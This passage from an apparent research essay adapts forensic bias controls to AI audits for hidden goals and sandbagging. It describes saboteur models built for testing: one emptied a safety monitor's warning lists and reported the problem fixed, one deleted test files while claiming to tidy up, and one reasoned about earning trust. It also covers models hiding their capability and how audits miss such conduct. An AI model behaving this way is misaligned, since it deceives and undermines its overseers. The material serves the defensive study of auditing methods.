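Experts also disagree about the right order. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse. Nineteen would read the transcript of the child's interview and then watch the recording, while 16 would do the reverse. Both groups would leave the suspect's statement until last. Otgaar and colleagues would start with the recording because it is more objective, but some of the psychologists wanted to delay it because the child's visible emotions could sway them. LSU-E does not specify whether the recording's objectivity should count for more than its potential to bias.

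Analysts also struggle to agree on which information is relevant. In a survey reported by CSAFE, forensic analysts directly contradicted each other on 45 out of 64 items.

Examining evidence in the wrong order can be a serious mistake. The pathologist who carried out the autopsy on George Floyd, whom a police officer killed by kneeling on his neck in 2020, chose not to watch the video of the death beforehand, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in a letter to the journal that had published LSU-E, argue that an autopsy after a death in custody should start with the circumstances of the death. They also propose that the examiner imagine the same facts with different people. If imagining a large man kneeling on a slight woman's neck would change the conclusion, the identities of the people are biasing it.

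### A protocol for an audit

The protocol below adapts LSU to an audit for hidden goals. The experiments on LSU tested people judging handwriting, offenders and deaths, so they cannot show how well it would work in an AI audit. Oberlader and Verschuere mention that other researchers have applied LSU-E to detecting deepfakes, but that task involves judging an image rather than a model's aims.

1. The case manager takes charge of the file and chooses the transcripts. These include any that alarmed the developer, mixed with ordinary ones from the target model and from another model. The case manager removes model names, dates, filenames and reasons for selection, but leaves in the system prompts, which the auditor needs. The case manager also fixes the order of the later steps and the rules for revision.
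2. The auditor reads the unlabelled transcripts. For each one, the auditor writes down what the model did, the most plausible innocent explanation, and how confident they are that it shows a hidden goal. The case manager keeps a copy that the auditor cannot edit.
3. The auditor reads unprompted descriptions from an NLA. These cover every transcript, at points in the text that the case manager chose by a fixed rule.
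4. The auditor puts neutral questions to an activation oracle, such as "What is the model recommending?", and asks them again without any activations.
5. The auditor asks directed questions about goals they now suspect, such as "Is the model trying to promote Northwind?", and puts the same questions to the ordinary transcripts.
6. The auditor receives the training data.
7. The case manager reveals the developer's suspicions and any earlier verdicts. The auditor tests any new idea on transcripts that they have not yet read.

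The NLA descriptions come before the questions because the wording of a question can suggest an answer. The auditor writes the directed questions in step 5 without yet knowing what the developer suspects. If the two independently identify the same goal, their agreement is some evidence for it.

The auditor logs every change of mind, with the new information and the reason. Suppose one transcript shows the model recommending Northwind's cheap database to a small shop:

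| New information | Judgement | Confidence | Reason for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Ordinary advice | High | First judgement |
| NLA descriptions | Ordinary advice | High | None |
| Neutral questions | Ordinary advice | High | None |
| Directed question | Ordinary advice | High | None: the oracle answers "Yes" even without activations |
| Training data | Possible promotion | Low | Hundreds of examples praise Northwind and none praise a competitor |
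| Developer's suspicion | Promotion | High | "Fits the pattern" |

A manager can check the reason for the first change by opening the training data. The second change has no such support, because the developer's suspicion is not new evidence about the transcript. Without the log, the manager would see only a confident final verdict. If the audit required a second review whenever a high-confidence judgement was overturned, the first change would also go to another auditor who had seen only the transcript.

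Placing the training data late is the most debatable part of this order. LSU-E's criteria of objectivity and relevance would both place it early, but it can also contain the explicit answer, as it did in the 2025 auditing game. Withholding the data from everyone until the end would have slowed the winning teams, who relied on it. The solution is to apply the protocol only to judging transcripts. Someone other than the transcript judge can search the training data from the first day and give the results to the case manager, who withholds them until step 6.

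An auditor short of time could drop steps 3 to 5, since the tools often add little. But skipping the record in step 2 makes no sense, because the record takes a few minutes per transcript and can't be made later. A record alone does not prevent bias, though. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers had recorded their own judgements first but still became more confident in its wrong answers.

### Separate sessions for an auditing agent

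An auditing agent has an advantage over a person here, because it can start again without the information. A new session contains only what the case manager puts in it, and the case manager can be an ordinary program that follows a list.

The first session receives only the transcripts. The second also receives the NLA descriptions, the third also receives the neutral questions and their answers, and so on up to the developer's suspicions. The program stores each verdict with its confidence and reasons.

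The later sessions should not receive the earlier verdicts, because an earlier score in the prompt can by itself change a language model's grade. This departs from linear sequential unmasking (LSU), in which examiners revise their own work. If each session judges independently, the program can compare the verdicts.

The audit should repeat every session several times to measure random error. If *p*₁ is the share of runs that flag a transcript before the agent receives a new item, and *p*₂ is the share afterwards, the item has shifted the verdict by *p*₂ − *p*₁. Suppose the agent flags the Northwind transcript in 2 of 20 runs when it has only the transcripts, in 4 of 20 when it has everything except the developer's suspicions, and in 15 of 20 when it has those too. The rise from 2 to 4 could easily be chance, but the rise from 4 to 15 almost certainly isn't. Because the suspicions contain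 no evidence about the transcript, this second rise directly measures contextual bias.

With separate sessions, the auditor can also test whether the order of the evidence affects the verdict. Half the runs could receive the training data before the NLA descriptions and half after them. If the final verdicts agree, the auditor need not worry about which comes first. The auditor can just as easily run the check that Freeman and Strömmer proposed, by replacing "Northwind" with an invented company name throughout the transcripts and comparing the verdicts.

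The CHIVE experiments made part of this comparison. The interpretability tools changed some of the predictors' answers but did not make them more accurate overall. If an audit found the same, the verdicts from the first session would be as accurate as the later ones and free of any bias the tools had added.

The sessions are separate only if no information leaks between them. An agent may have a memory that carries over, a shared folder of notes, or a standing instruction that mentions the suspected goal. A session that writes directed questions must know which goal they are about, so a different session should judge the answers. That session still needs to see the questions, because it cannot interpret a "yes" without them. Like the paired test, using separate sessions cannot reveal expectations that the agent learned in training.

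The staffing objection is much weaker for an agent. Judging 200 transcripts ten times with each of six sets of information would require 12,000 verdicts. Popov paid about $36 for nearly as many gradings. Audit transcripts may be much longer than the texts Popov used, but the cost should still be small compared with an auditor's salary.

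## What does blind verification catch, and can an AI be a blind verifier?

In tests of fingerprint examiners, a second examiner working independently would have caught every false match and most of the missed matches. An AI can easily check a verdict without knowing what it was, because a new session starts with no memory of earlier ones. But if both sessions use the same model, the second may repeat many of the first's mistakes.

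### Open and blind verification

Verification is the last step of a fingerprint examination, in which a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. The second examiner knows that conclusion in open verification but not in blind verification. In the Mayfield case, all three experts who confirmed the false match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

American guidelines from 2002 required verification of every identification but left it optional for exclusions and inconclusive results. Under that rule, verifiers who receive a print can guess that a colleague has identified it. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues point out in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011) that to keep verifiers truly blind, a laboratory has to send them prints that received a mix of conclusions.

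### What a second fingerprint examiner catches

That paper reports the FBI's test of 169 examiners. Each compared about 100 of 744 pairs of prints, so an average of 23 people saw each pair. The researchers could treat any two people who saw the same pair as an examiner and a blind verifier, although nobody in the test was verifying anyone else's work.

Five examiners made six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people. Other examiners compared those six pairs 143 times without repeating any of the errors, so a blind verifier would very probably have caught each one.

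Missed matches were much more common, at 7.5% of comparisons, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. The rate was 5.3% when the researchers also counted prints that examiners had rejected as unusable. If errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude a true match about 0.3% of the time (5.3% × 5.3%). The researchers' estimate from the data was higher, at 0.85%, because many examiners make the same mistake on some prints. Distortion in one suspect's print led 15 of 18 examiners to wrongly exclude it, so a blind verifier would probably have confirmed that error.

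Seven months later, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 of the examiners some of the same pairs again without telling them. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), they found that examiners corrected 69.9% of their own missed matches and estimated that a different examiner would have caught 81%. Much of the difference arose because error-prone examiners made a disproportionate share of the mistakes, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to be more accurate.

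A newer test of 156 examiners gave similar results. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports false matches in 0.2% of responses to prints from different people. One participant made most of these errors, and no other examiner repeated any of them. Examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of true matches, comparable to the earlier 5.3%. Other examiners reproduced 15% of the wrong exclusions in the newer test.

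These studies show how useful an independent second opinion is, but not how much less useful it is when the verifier knows the first conclusion. Open verification did well in one test. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) asked examiners whether they agreed with other participants' conclusions, so the verifiers apparently knew what those were. Fourteen verifiers received 17 false matches between them, and none agreed with any. However, the researchers thought many of the study's false matches were clerical slips, which a verifier can easily spot.

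In another part of the study, examiners saw two earlier conclusions before giving their own, and accepted false matches 3.5% of the time. They confirmed 73.0% of correct matches, compared with 94.2% in the ordinary verification task. If they had simply deferred to their colleagues, they would have confirmed more correct matches, but the comparison is weak because the two tasks used different sets of prints.

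### Firearms examiners in real cases

A Dutch field study published in January 2020 compared blind and open review of bullets and cartridge cases in real casework. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, reviewers disagreed with 42.3% of the proposed conclusions under blind review and 12.5% under open review. The odds of disagreement were therefore about five times as high under blind review (0.73 versus 0.14).

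A proposed conclusion also had about 2.5 times higher odds of becoming the final one if it came from a higher-status examiner. Scurich and Albright (2026) add in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the gap between blind and open review was wider when the first examiner outranked the second, which they regard as clear evidence of bias.

The study is good evidence that reviewers who know a colleague's conclusion are more likely to endorse it. It can't show that the blind reviewers were more accurate, because nobody knew which gun had fired the bullets. The disagreements were about how strong the evidence was, so some may have been small.

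Competent examiners also disagree when neither has made a clear mistake. *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?* (Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues, 2020) attributes differences to each examiner's own unstated threshold for reaching a conclusion. In the 2011 test, 23% of decisions on true matches were not identifications, even though at least one other examiner had correctly identified the same pair. In most of these cases, the examiner judged the print too poor to decide.

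### When agreement is misleading

Scurich and Albright call open verification, in which the verifier knows the first examiner's conclusion, "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. This seems too harsh, since such a verifier can still catch a clerical slip. But they are right that the agreement proves little. They describe a firearms examiner who wrongly matched a bullet in a 2023 proficiency test, and a colleague who knew that conclusion, checked it and agreed without further discussion.

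Blind verification might not have been enough in that test either. About one in five participants wrongly matched each of three bullets to the gun, so a randomly chosen blind verifier would have had about a one in five chance of making the same mistake. Some participants had assumed that at least one bullet must match, and hiding the first examiner's answer would not have corrected that assumption if the verifier shared it.

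Adding examiners does not always prevent errors. Scientific American's *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure* describes how three examiners at the Rhode Island state laboratory wrongly matched cartridge cases from a crime scene to a particular gun. Scurich and Albright say the cartridge cases differed in basic features that should have ruled out a match.

When two verdicts conflict, choosing the more cautious one is not always safe. In the 2011 test, one examiner's identification contradicted another's exclusion in 7.7% of paired conclusions on true matches, but in only 0.23% of those on prints from different people. So the exclusion was usually the mistake, although this would change if true matches were very rare. When verdicts disagree, an audit should review the transcript again, preferably by giving it to a third judge who knows neither verdict.

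### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two examiners each miss a flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, and each misses a flaw with probability *p*, the chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, the probability that both examiners miss a flaw is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The second examiner then catches fewer than half of the flaws that the first one missed.

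The 2012 fingerprint results imply a correlation of about 0.11 between missed matches by different examiners, and about 0.23 between one examiner's missed matches seven months apart. For comparison, the table applies these values to examiners who miss 10% of flaws.

| Correlation | Both miss the flaw | Second examiner catches the first one's misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
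| 0.11 (two fingerprint examiners) | 2.0% | 80% |
| 0.23 (same examiner, months later) | 3.1% | 69% |
| 0.5 (illustration) | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0% | 0% |

The correlation between two AI judges' errors depends on the models and the task. An auditor can estimate it by giving both judges the same test cases with planted flaws. Suppose each judge misses 20 of 200 flaws. If their errors were independent, both would miss about two of the same flaws. If both miss the same 11, the correlation is 0.5.

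Running more sessions of one model reduces only the errors that vary from session to session. Suppose a model never recognises 5% of flaws and randomly misses each of the others about 5.3% of the time. The share of flaws that every session misses is 10% with one session, about 5.3% with two, and about 5% with ten, and catching the flaws that remain requires a different kind of judge.

### Why AI verifiers may share mistakes

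Two sessions of one model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and habits of interpretation. If the first session reads an evasive answer as politeness, the second may well do the same, even though it hasn't seen the first one's verdict.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026), describes a hypothetical AI agent that does alignment research and produces ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Taken as independent evidence, the papers make scheming look unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, the real probability of scheming is much higher.

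Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of correlated uncertainty. Agents may share weights, training data and training methods, including a reward model whose biases they all learn. Human reviewers also share biases. Studies often use the same assumptions and techniques, whoever carries them out. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of findings can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing judges in pairs may miss some of the dependence.

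An agent could pick out a few key papers, so that people have less evidence to combine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the agent's judgement about which papers matter. They suggest borrowing methods from engineering safety cases, such as diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

Bowkis and colleagues explain how errors could arise, but they did not measure how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Although their argument concerns whole research programmes, it also applies when an auditor only wants a second verdict on a transcript, because a judge's weights and training affect every verdict it gives.

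Information about the first verdict can also leak in ways that a person might not notice. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that reveals a test's purpose to the model by naming a file "scheming_test.py". An auditing agent could easily save a transcript in a folder called "suspicious" and pass that folder to a supposedly blind verifier. The program that prepares the verifier's files should therefore remove filenames, folder names, notes and highlighting.

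### Auditors that already know the case

Removing information from a prompt does not remove what a model learned in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not learned the published account of the 2025 game. If an agent had learned that account, it could see chocolate in a recipe, recall the explanation and write a winning report without discovering anything.

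That choice protected the test from one source of shared knowledge, but the target model, the auditing agent and the model that graded the reports all came from Anthropic. To check the grader, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted its instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. They then used the same instructions for every run.

A case manager can keep a police report from an examiner, but a trained model has no comparable document to remove. What it learned about a published case is spread across billions of weights that also store everything else it learned. An instruction to ignore the case would only bring it up. Further training might teach the model not to mention the case, but the information could still influence its verdict. Bersia and Gaintseva found something similar when they trained activation oracles on a model that was hiding a word. The oracles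 often failed to report the word, although it was still detectable inside them.

It is therefore safer to choose an auditor that was never trained on the answer than to try to make one forget it. The obvious candidate is a model whose training data ends before the case became public, though older models are usually less capable. Asking a model whether it was trained on the case is a weaker check, because it may fail to recall a paper by title but still recognise the details.

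A real audit has no published answer, but a verifier may have learned about the target model's developer, its earlier versions or flaws people often find in such models. Removing the target's name helps only partly. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can detect authorship from subtle clues, so a verifier might recognise the target from its style.

### Choosing a verifier

| Verifier | Mistakes it is likely to share with the first judge | Main drawback |
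|---|---|---|
| New session of the same model | Those that come from its weights | Mostly reduces random error |
| Another developer's model | Those that come from similar training data and methods | The developer must share its transcripts |
| Person reading raw transcripts | Those that people and models trained on human approval both tend to miss | Slow and expensive |

A new session of the same model is worth running because it is cheap and shows how stable the verdict is. But it should not count as a second opinion. If Sonnet 4.6 repeated its audit of the 2025 model, for example, it would probably search the post-training data first again.

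Another developer's model is the better choice for checking every transcript because it has different weights. It may still have learned from much of the same public text, and companies train their models in similar ways. A developer may also be unwilling to send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor, but it could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

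A human verifier's errors may still be correlated with the first judge's, even though the two share no weights. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback makes an AI's work look correct to people, so the remaining errors are mostly ones people tend to overlook. They also warn that reviewers facing large volumes of AI-generated work may rush and catch fewer mistakes.

It would be sensible to have another developer's model check every transcript, and a person read the ones on which the two models disagree, mixed with a random sample of those both cleared. The person shouldn't know which are which, and has to read the raw transcripts, because a summary by the first model would reveal its verdict and leave out whatever it had treated as unimportant.

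### Why clean verdicts need checking too

Laboratories have mostly verified identifications rather than exclusions, because a false identification can send an innocent person to prison and because exclusions are numerous. Yet wrong exclusions were far more common than wrong identifications in the FBI's tests. In an audit for hidden goals, the equivalent of a wrong exclusion is clearing a model that has a hidden goal, which may be the more dangerous mistake.

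Checking only the adverse verdicts can make that error more common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts show a hidden goal. The first judge misses 10% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. It therefore flags 135 transcripts, 90 of them correctly, and clears 865, including 10 that it should have flagged.

If an independent verifier with the same error rates checks only the 135 flagged transcripts, and the audit drops every flag the verifier doesn't confirm, false alarms fall from 45 to about two. But the verifier also rejects nine of the 90 correct flags, so the audit misses 19 transcripts instead of 10. A developer that hopes to release the model may find this kind of review attractive because it can remove flags but can't add them.

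If the verifier also checks the 865 cleared transcripts, it should find nine of the 10 that the first judge missed. It will also wrongly flag about 43 others, which someone has to examine. If the two judges' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the verifier should find only four or five of the 10.

A person who spends ten minutes on each transcript would need about 144 hours to check all 865, so a developer may check only a sample. A random sample of 100 has a 71% chance of including at least one of the 10 missed transcripts. It can reveal that the first judge misses some transcripts, but it won't find most of them.

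When the clean verdict covers a whole audit, the verifier needs to do more than reread transcripts, because the first agent may never have produced the one that would have exposed a hidden goal. The verifier needs access to the target model so that it can run its own search, without seeing the first agent's prompts or report. The auditor can then compare the two search logs. If both agents spent their time looking for flattery and sabotage, their agreement is weak evidence that the model has no secret loyalty to a cloud company.

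## How can known-answer tests show whether an audit is biased?

In a known-answer test, the organiser knows the correct answer to a case but the examiner does not. If the test includes sound models, the organiser can check how often auditors wrongly accuse one, and whether they do so more often when the brief suggests that something is wrong. Two recent tests of AI audits included sound models, but each used only five models in total, too few to measure how often an audit raises false alarms.

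### Cases with nothing to find

A test like AuditBench, with only flawed models, can't reveal false accusations. The organiser needs both flawed and sound models to measure the detection rate (the share of flawed models the auditor accuses) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound models it accuses).

These two rates measure accuracy. To measure contextual bias, the organiser has to extend the paired test to whole audits by having the same models audited under different briefs.

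The sound models also have to be believable. If only the flawed models have had extra training, an auditor can do well by detecting that training, without looking for a goal. The organiser can prevent this by giving the sound models similar training on harmless material.

### Evidence line-ups

A fingerprint examiner usually compares a crime-scene print with the print of one suspect, which hints that the two might match. In an evidence line-up, the examiner compares it with several prints: the suspect's and some "fillers" from people known to be innocent. The examiner doesn't know which print is the suspect's, so can't be swayed towards it by information about the suspect. A match to a filler is always a mistake, so a laboratory can detect some errors even in real cases, where nobody knows whether the suspect is guilty.

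*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) tested line-ups on 347 undergraduates and 105 forensic science students. Each participant judged eight crime-scene prints, four of which came from the suspect. Some participants compared each one with the suspect's print alone. Others compared it with the suspect's print and three fillers, and were told of their mistake whenever they chose a filler.

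| Result | Suspect's print alone | Line-up of four |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates: matched a guilty suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Undergraduates: matched an innocent suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Undergraduates: matched anyone when the suspect was innocent | 35.7% | 73.3% |
| Forensic students: matched a guilty suspect | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Forensic students: matched an innocent suspect | 29.9% | 9.7% |
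| Forensic students: matched anyone when the suspect was innocent | 29.9% | 62.8% |

Line-ups protected innocent suspects because most false matches fell on fillers, although participants made about twice as many false matches with a line-up as without one when the suspect was innocent. Among the undergraduates, a match to the suspect became stronger evidence of guilt: it was 2.9 times as likely for a guilty suspect as for an innocent one, up from 1.9. But "no match" became weaker evidence of innocence, going from 2.0 to 1.3 times as likely for an innocent suspect as for a guilty one. Participants were also more overconfident in their matches with line-ups, despite the feedback.

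Professionals seem to react differently. *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* reports that, with line-ups, 43 experienced examiners made fewer correct identifications and called more comparisons inconclusive, an answer that Rath and colleagues did not allow. Errors were rare, but the line-ups revealed a few that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The evidence that line-ups reduce contextual bias comes from novices. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports two experiments in which line-ups weakened the effect of suggestive case information. The second suggests that a laboratory could reserve line-ups for verifying conclusions, which would save a lot of work.

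In an AI audit, a judge could receive the suspicious transcript mixed with three ordinary ones as fillers and say which, if any, shows a hidden goal. The fillers would have to cover the same subject as the suspicious transcript, or the judge could easily pick it out. Auditors would also be less sure that the fillers are innocent than in a fingerprint test, because an ordinary model may have a flaw that nobody has found, while a filler print is known to come from someone other than the suspect.

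Rath and colleagues also describe an untested alternative, in which a go-between gives the examiner two separate comparisons, one from the case and one with a known answer, without saying which is which. This would suit an LLM judge well because a program can put each transcript in its own session, so the judge can't pick the most suspicious of four.

### Made-up cases in Houston

People may take more care when they know they are being tested. When the US Centers for Disease Control compared announced and disguised tests in medical laboratories, most had perfect scores on the announced tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones.

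The Houston Forensic Science Center therefore disguises tests as ordinary cases. Its quality staff make the evidence, for example by asking volunteers to handle knives and sunglasses, and submit it under the names of police officers who have agreed to help. The analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases are tests. An analyst who spots a test wins a $10 gift card, and one who wrongly reports a real case as a test owes the director a dollar. Analysts have recognised tests because the handwriting on the forms was too neat and, in one case, because a crowbar had been held in an unnatural way.

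*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that quality staff submitted 973 disguised test samples from 2015 to 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. The programme covered drugs, firearms, DNA and digital evidence as well as fingerprints, so the disguise can work for many kinds of evidence.

*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) analysed 376 fingerprints from 144 of the made-up cases. Examiners made no false matches, but they did make other errors. When the right person was in the database, only 41.7% of searches listed that person as a candidate. A test that gave examiners two prints to compare would have missed this weakness because it would not have included a search.

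Finding no false matches in 376 prints doesn't mean that the false-match rate is zero. Even if an examiner could have made a false match on every print, a true rate of 0.8% would produce none about one time in 20.

The organiser's answer can also be wrong. A Houston analyst once reported both cocaine and methamphetamine in a test sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, and the quality staff had probably contaminated the sample. Likewise, an organiser who calls a model sound should accept that an auditor who reports a flaw in it may be right.

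A developer could copy the Houston programme by secretly including sound models and models with planted flaws in its auditors' normal work. Human auditors would probably notice, because they usually know which models their employer is about to release. An auditing agent is easier to test without detection because it has only the information from its prompt, tools and training, as long as that information doesn't include details of the test models from published papers.

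### The saboteur game

Anthropic uses Claude models to help build their successors, so a model that wanted to sabotage the company could do so from the inside. Anthropic has cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its models are not sabotaging it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested whether a lighter version of such an audit would detect a saboteur.

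They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's code and internal affairs. To make a saboteur, they instructed the model to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded its replies. They then deleted the instructions and the model's private reasoning, and trained the model on what was left. They made three saboteurs:

- One learned subtle sabotage from coding tasks and from questions about the company.
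- One learned subtle sabotage from coding tasks, and also trained on documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it violate safety and ethics.
- One learned blatant sabotage from coding tasks, such as deleting test files while claiming to tidy up.

None of the three learned to hide its sabotage from an audit. The two sound models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

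An internal version of Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing agent, then tested all five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the other models.

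Some of the evidence was obvious. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem solved. Another refused to release a model without permission, but in its private reasoning it mentioned a "hidden goal" of sabotage and noted that refusing might earn it trust.

Working alone, the agent identified only the blatant saboteur. For the other two, it had produced incriminating transcripts and almost always flagged them correctly when it judged them individually. But it did not call these models saboteurs in its final reports, and their average scores were no worse than those of the sound models. Treutlein and colleagues think the evidence was lost among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

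An average can hide sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 395 of a model's 400 transcripts score 3 out of 10 for misbehaviour and the other five score 10. The average is 3.09, barely above the 3.00 of a model with no sabotage. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that the agent had rated bizarre.

Reading the worst transcripts can mislead an auditor, because even a sound model's worst transcript can look bad. One of the sound models, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for more clear examples of sabotage by that model and found none. If the game had included only saboteurs, it could not have shown whether auditors who read this way would also condemn sound models.

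The choice of sound models made the game harder, because both misbehaved more than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the sound models had behaved as well as the released model. The game was easy in other respects, because the saboteurs sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic and Bowman knew what kind of flaw he was looking for. A saboteur whose work looked like honest mistakes, or that behaved well whenever it recognised an audit, would be much harder to catch.

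### How much five models can prove

Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. If the auditor knew there were exactly three saboteurs, a random guess would be right one time in 10, because there are ten ways to choose three models from five. Bowman was clearly not guessing, since he found explicit statements of intent to sabotage. The game is good evidence that a person working with this agent can catch an overt saboteur.

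The game gives much less evidence about false alarms. If an audit wrongly accuses a share *f* of sound models, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accuses neither of two sound models is (1 − *f*)². An audit that wrongly accused 78% of sound models would therefore still have about a 5% chance of accusing neither. By the same reasoning, an audit that detected only 37% of saboteurs would have about a 5% chance of catching three out of three.

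An auditor would have to clear 29 sound models without a mistake to bring the upper limit on the false-alarm rate down to 10%, and 59 to bring it down to 5%. Twenty-nine models trained from the same starting model would be weaker evidence, because an auditor who misreads one may misread them all.

Measuring the effect of a brief takes even more models. If a suspicious brief raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%, an organiser needs about 200 sound models for each brief to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 80 would be enough if the organiser had the same models audited under both briefs and the suspicious brief only added false alarms, never removing any.

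### Sound models designed to look suspicious

Auditors did badly in an earlier game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could spot sandbagging, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones, and deliberately made some of the sound models look odd. One of these overused double negatives, and another sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic as it reasoned.

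A second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. It wrongly accused all three sound models of sandbagging, putting the chance above 90% for each. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but cleared the other, Cedar, which it called "the only model that should be deployed".

The third sound model was a copy of a small, weak model, with added layers that did nothing. The auditors had the original for comparison and knew it was sound, but they did not know the third model was a copy of it. They put the chance that the copy was sandbagging at 95%. The added layers made the copy look larger than it was, so its ordinary results may have seemed suspiciously poor.

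In a second round, the auditors could also train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The auditors also cleared one of the sound models, but they still accused the other two and dropped their correct suspicion of the other sandbagger. In the end, they judged two of the five models correctly.

Auditors raised no false alarms on the two sound models in one game, but falsely accused all three in the first round of the sandbagging game. With only five sound models, this difference could be luck. If the false-alarm rate were the same in both games, three false alarms among five sound models would all fall in the sandbagging game one time in 10. The games also differed in what the auditors were looking for and in how hard the organisers tried to mislead them. Taylor and colleagues say their numbers are too small to estimate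 error rates.

A larger test could still mislead if its planted flaws behave differently from natural ones. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), an auditing agent investigated 163 models with planted medical biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. The agent found racial biases most easily and age biases least easily. Among models with the racial bias, an interpretability tool revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. These are only correlations, but they are a reason to plant each flaw in several ways before trusting a detection rate.

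### Controls for tools

An auditor can also give a tool a case with nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tools for explaining neural networks have a similar problem. In its example, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The network had learned nothing, but some of its activations appeared to track whether a review was positive or negative. A simple classifier trained on those activations also distinguished positive from negative reviews better than chance.

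The first result, like the salmon result, comes from running many tests without correcting for their number. An auditor who tests 200 features of a sound model, and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, should expect about 10 false findings. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% here, removes most of them.

The classifier's success is harder to attribute to chance. A network with random weights still passes along information about the words in a sentence, and a classifier can learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. Its success therefore shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it or has learned anything about opinions. The relevant comparison is between the trained network and the random one.

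An audit could use several controls of this kind. The first three in the table come from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

| Control | What the auditor does | What a similar finding would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Runs the tool on a copy with random weights | The finding comes from the text or the tool |
| Partly reset network | Gives random weights to one block of layers | The finding does not depend on that block |
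| Partly trained network | Uses a version saved earlier in training | The finding predates the later training |
| Empty input | Gives an LLM judge the brief and a blank transcript | The brief alone produces the verdict |
| Unmodified model | Runs the same prompts on a version without the suspect training | Ordinary models show the same thing |

Running an activation oracle without activations is another empty-input control. A random network is a weaker control for an oracle or an NLA, because these tools were trained on activations from trained models. They may produce nonsense when given anything else, and nonsense that doesn't mention a hidden goal is weak evidence that the tool is unbiased. An unmodified model, if the developer has one, is a better control because its activations resemble the target's, so the tool will probably describe them just as fluently.

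One control model is rarely enough, because sound models also differ from each other. Suppose the tool mentions deception more often for the target than for any of 19 comparable sound models. If the target were sound too, it would have a one in 20 chance of ranking highest. With one control model, that chance would be one in two.

### What false alarms do to an accusation

A modest false-alarm rate can make most accusations wrong if few models have hidden goals. Let *p* be the share of models with a hidden goal, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The share of accusations that are correct is

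*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and the audit detects 80% of those 50. It correctly flags 40 models, whatever its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Sound models accused | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 30% |
| 20% | 190 | 17% |
| 78% | 741 | 5% |

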